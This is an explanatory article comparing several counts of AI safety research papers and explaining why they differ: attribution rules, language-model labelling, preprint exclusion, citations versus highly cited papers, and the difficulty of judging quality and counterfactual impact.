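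The conference analysis counts a paper as led by a company only if the company's authors led the work, but it is less strict with other organisations. It counts some papers as led by Mila, the Montreal institute, when a Mila member only co-wrote or mentored the work. Training programmes such as MATS can get credit for papers that mention them only in the acknowledgments. MATS came first with 48 papers and Mila second with 46, but their lead over Google DeepMind's 42 may be due only to these rules.

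Strauss and colleagues assign each author to a single institution, giving preference to the 11 they study. Someone who lists both Toronto and Anthropic, as Roger Grosse could, would therefore count only toward Anthropic.

Lists based on organisations can also miss papers by doctoral students. In a comment on the 2020 database, Steinhardt pointed to two 2019 papers whose first author was his student Dan Hendrycks. The database included the one with co-authors at DeepMind but not the other, which had four times as many citations. He thought this bias probably hurt junior doctoral students most. The compilers had found papers by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by searching the references of review articles. They added the missing paper after his comment.

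### How the language model's labels affect the results

The language model that classified the papers read only titles and abstracts, so its labels for borderline papers are guesses. It labelled nine of 2,701 conference papers as safety in 2019, so it wrongly included at most nine that year. But borderline papers have since become much more common, because almost any paper on language models can now mention alignment. Some of the growth in safety papers probably comes from a change in how researchers describe their work. The analysts published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual decisions.

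Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a very similar trend. They also used language models to analyze 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This agreement provides only limited confirmation, because 59% of their papers came from the same three conferences and their definition of safety was about as narrow.

Silva and Oduro call such definitions "a design choice". They assigned each paper to only one class and put discrimination under ethics, which partly explains why only eight of their 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They see that low figure as evidence that the field neglects harm to Black people. The effect of the classification doesn't answer their objection to defining safety this way.

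### A broader measure

The broadest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose definition of safety includes topics such as fairness and explainable machine learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a model to find these articles, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

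Two other counts use narrower definitions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find papers about safety but not ethics at 12 conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 known papers and grew by adding papers that cited at least three of them.

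| Count | Where the papers came from | Period | Safety papers | Share of papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI research at 11 institutions | 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
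| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Citations of known safety papers | Since 2020 | Nearly 4,000 | Unknown |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |

ETO's rankings put universities much closer to companies. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon had the most articles among each year's most-cited 10%. ETO and Strauss and colleagues can both be right, because ETO counts highly cited articles rather than adding up their citations. Suppose a company has one paper with 13,000 citations, and a university has 40 papers with 200 each, enough to put all of them in the top 10%. The company has more citations, 13,000 to 8,000, but the university has 40 times as many highly cited papers.

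The order at the top isn't stable, however. Google had the largest number of highly cited articles in ETO's earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. Stanford and MIT followed. Because the leader can change when the period moves by one year, a lead is weak evidence about which institution matters most.

### Why the two main counts seem to disagree

Strauss and colleagues' results are compatible with the conference analysis, because a few companies can write a small and shrinking share of the papers and still get most of the attention. Even in Strauss and colleagues' data, universities published more safety papers, and the companies' advantage was in citations, which the conference analysis doesn't count. The conference analysis also includes authors from anywhere in the world and covers a later period. About three quarters of its safety papers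 are from 2025 and 2026, while theirs end in March 2025.

The conference analysis also understates what companies do, because it leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts. *Constitutional AI* came out as a preprint, and Anthropic published its dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet's features on its own website. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure this kind of work by collecting 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, on safety and other subjects. But, as it notes, a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a list of papers, so these counts can't simply be added to the conference totals.

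Leaving out preprints can be reasonable. Roytburg and Miller did so because preprints haven't passed peer review, and because researchers often post a paper online before a conference accepts it, so the same work could count twice. Excluding them probably favours universities, since their students need conference papers more than company employees do.

Counts of public work leave out research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

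### Quality, adoption and what would have happened anyway

Citations are a poor measure of quality. When Google DeepMind's researchers criticised contrast-consistent search, they had to cite it, and that citation counts as much as one from somebody who found the method useful. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* warns that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and compares them to popularity on Twitter. The conference analysts wanted to score papers by how much they might reduce the risk of human extinction, but found that language models were bad at judging this. The person who built the citation-based database thinks most of its nearly 4,000 papers aren't substantive, but this is one newcomer's opinion.

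Citations also do not show whether companies still use a method such as direct preference optimisation. A saturated benchmark like MMLU can keep gaining citations because people still report scores on it.

The counts also credit papers to the places where their authors worked, not where they trained. Collin Burns's research on finding what models internally represent as true counts for Berkeley, and his work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones counts for OpenAI. A university group that trains a very good researcher can therefore raise a company's count. Measuring the groups' influence would require data on each author's career, which none of these counts includes.

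It is even harder to know whether someone else would soon have found the same result. The compilers of the 2020 database tried to exclude papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about advanced AI, so they doubted that Hendrycks's robustness papers belonged. Steinhardt disagreed. He accepted that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but thought the same was true of most of the listed papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Because models change so quickly, having a result three years earlier can be very valuable.
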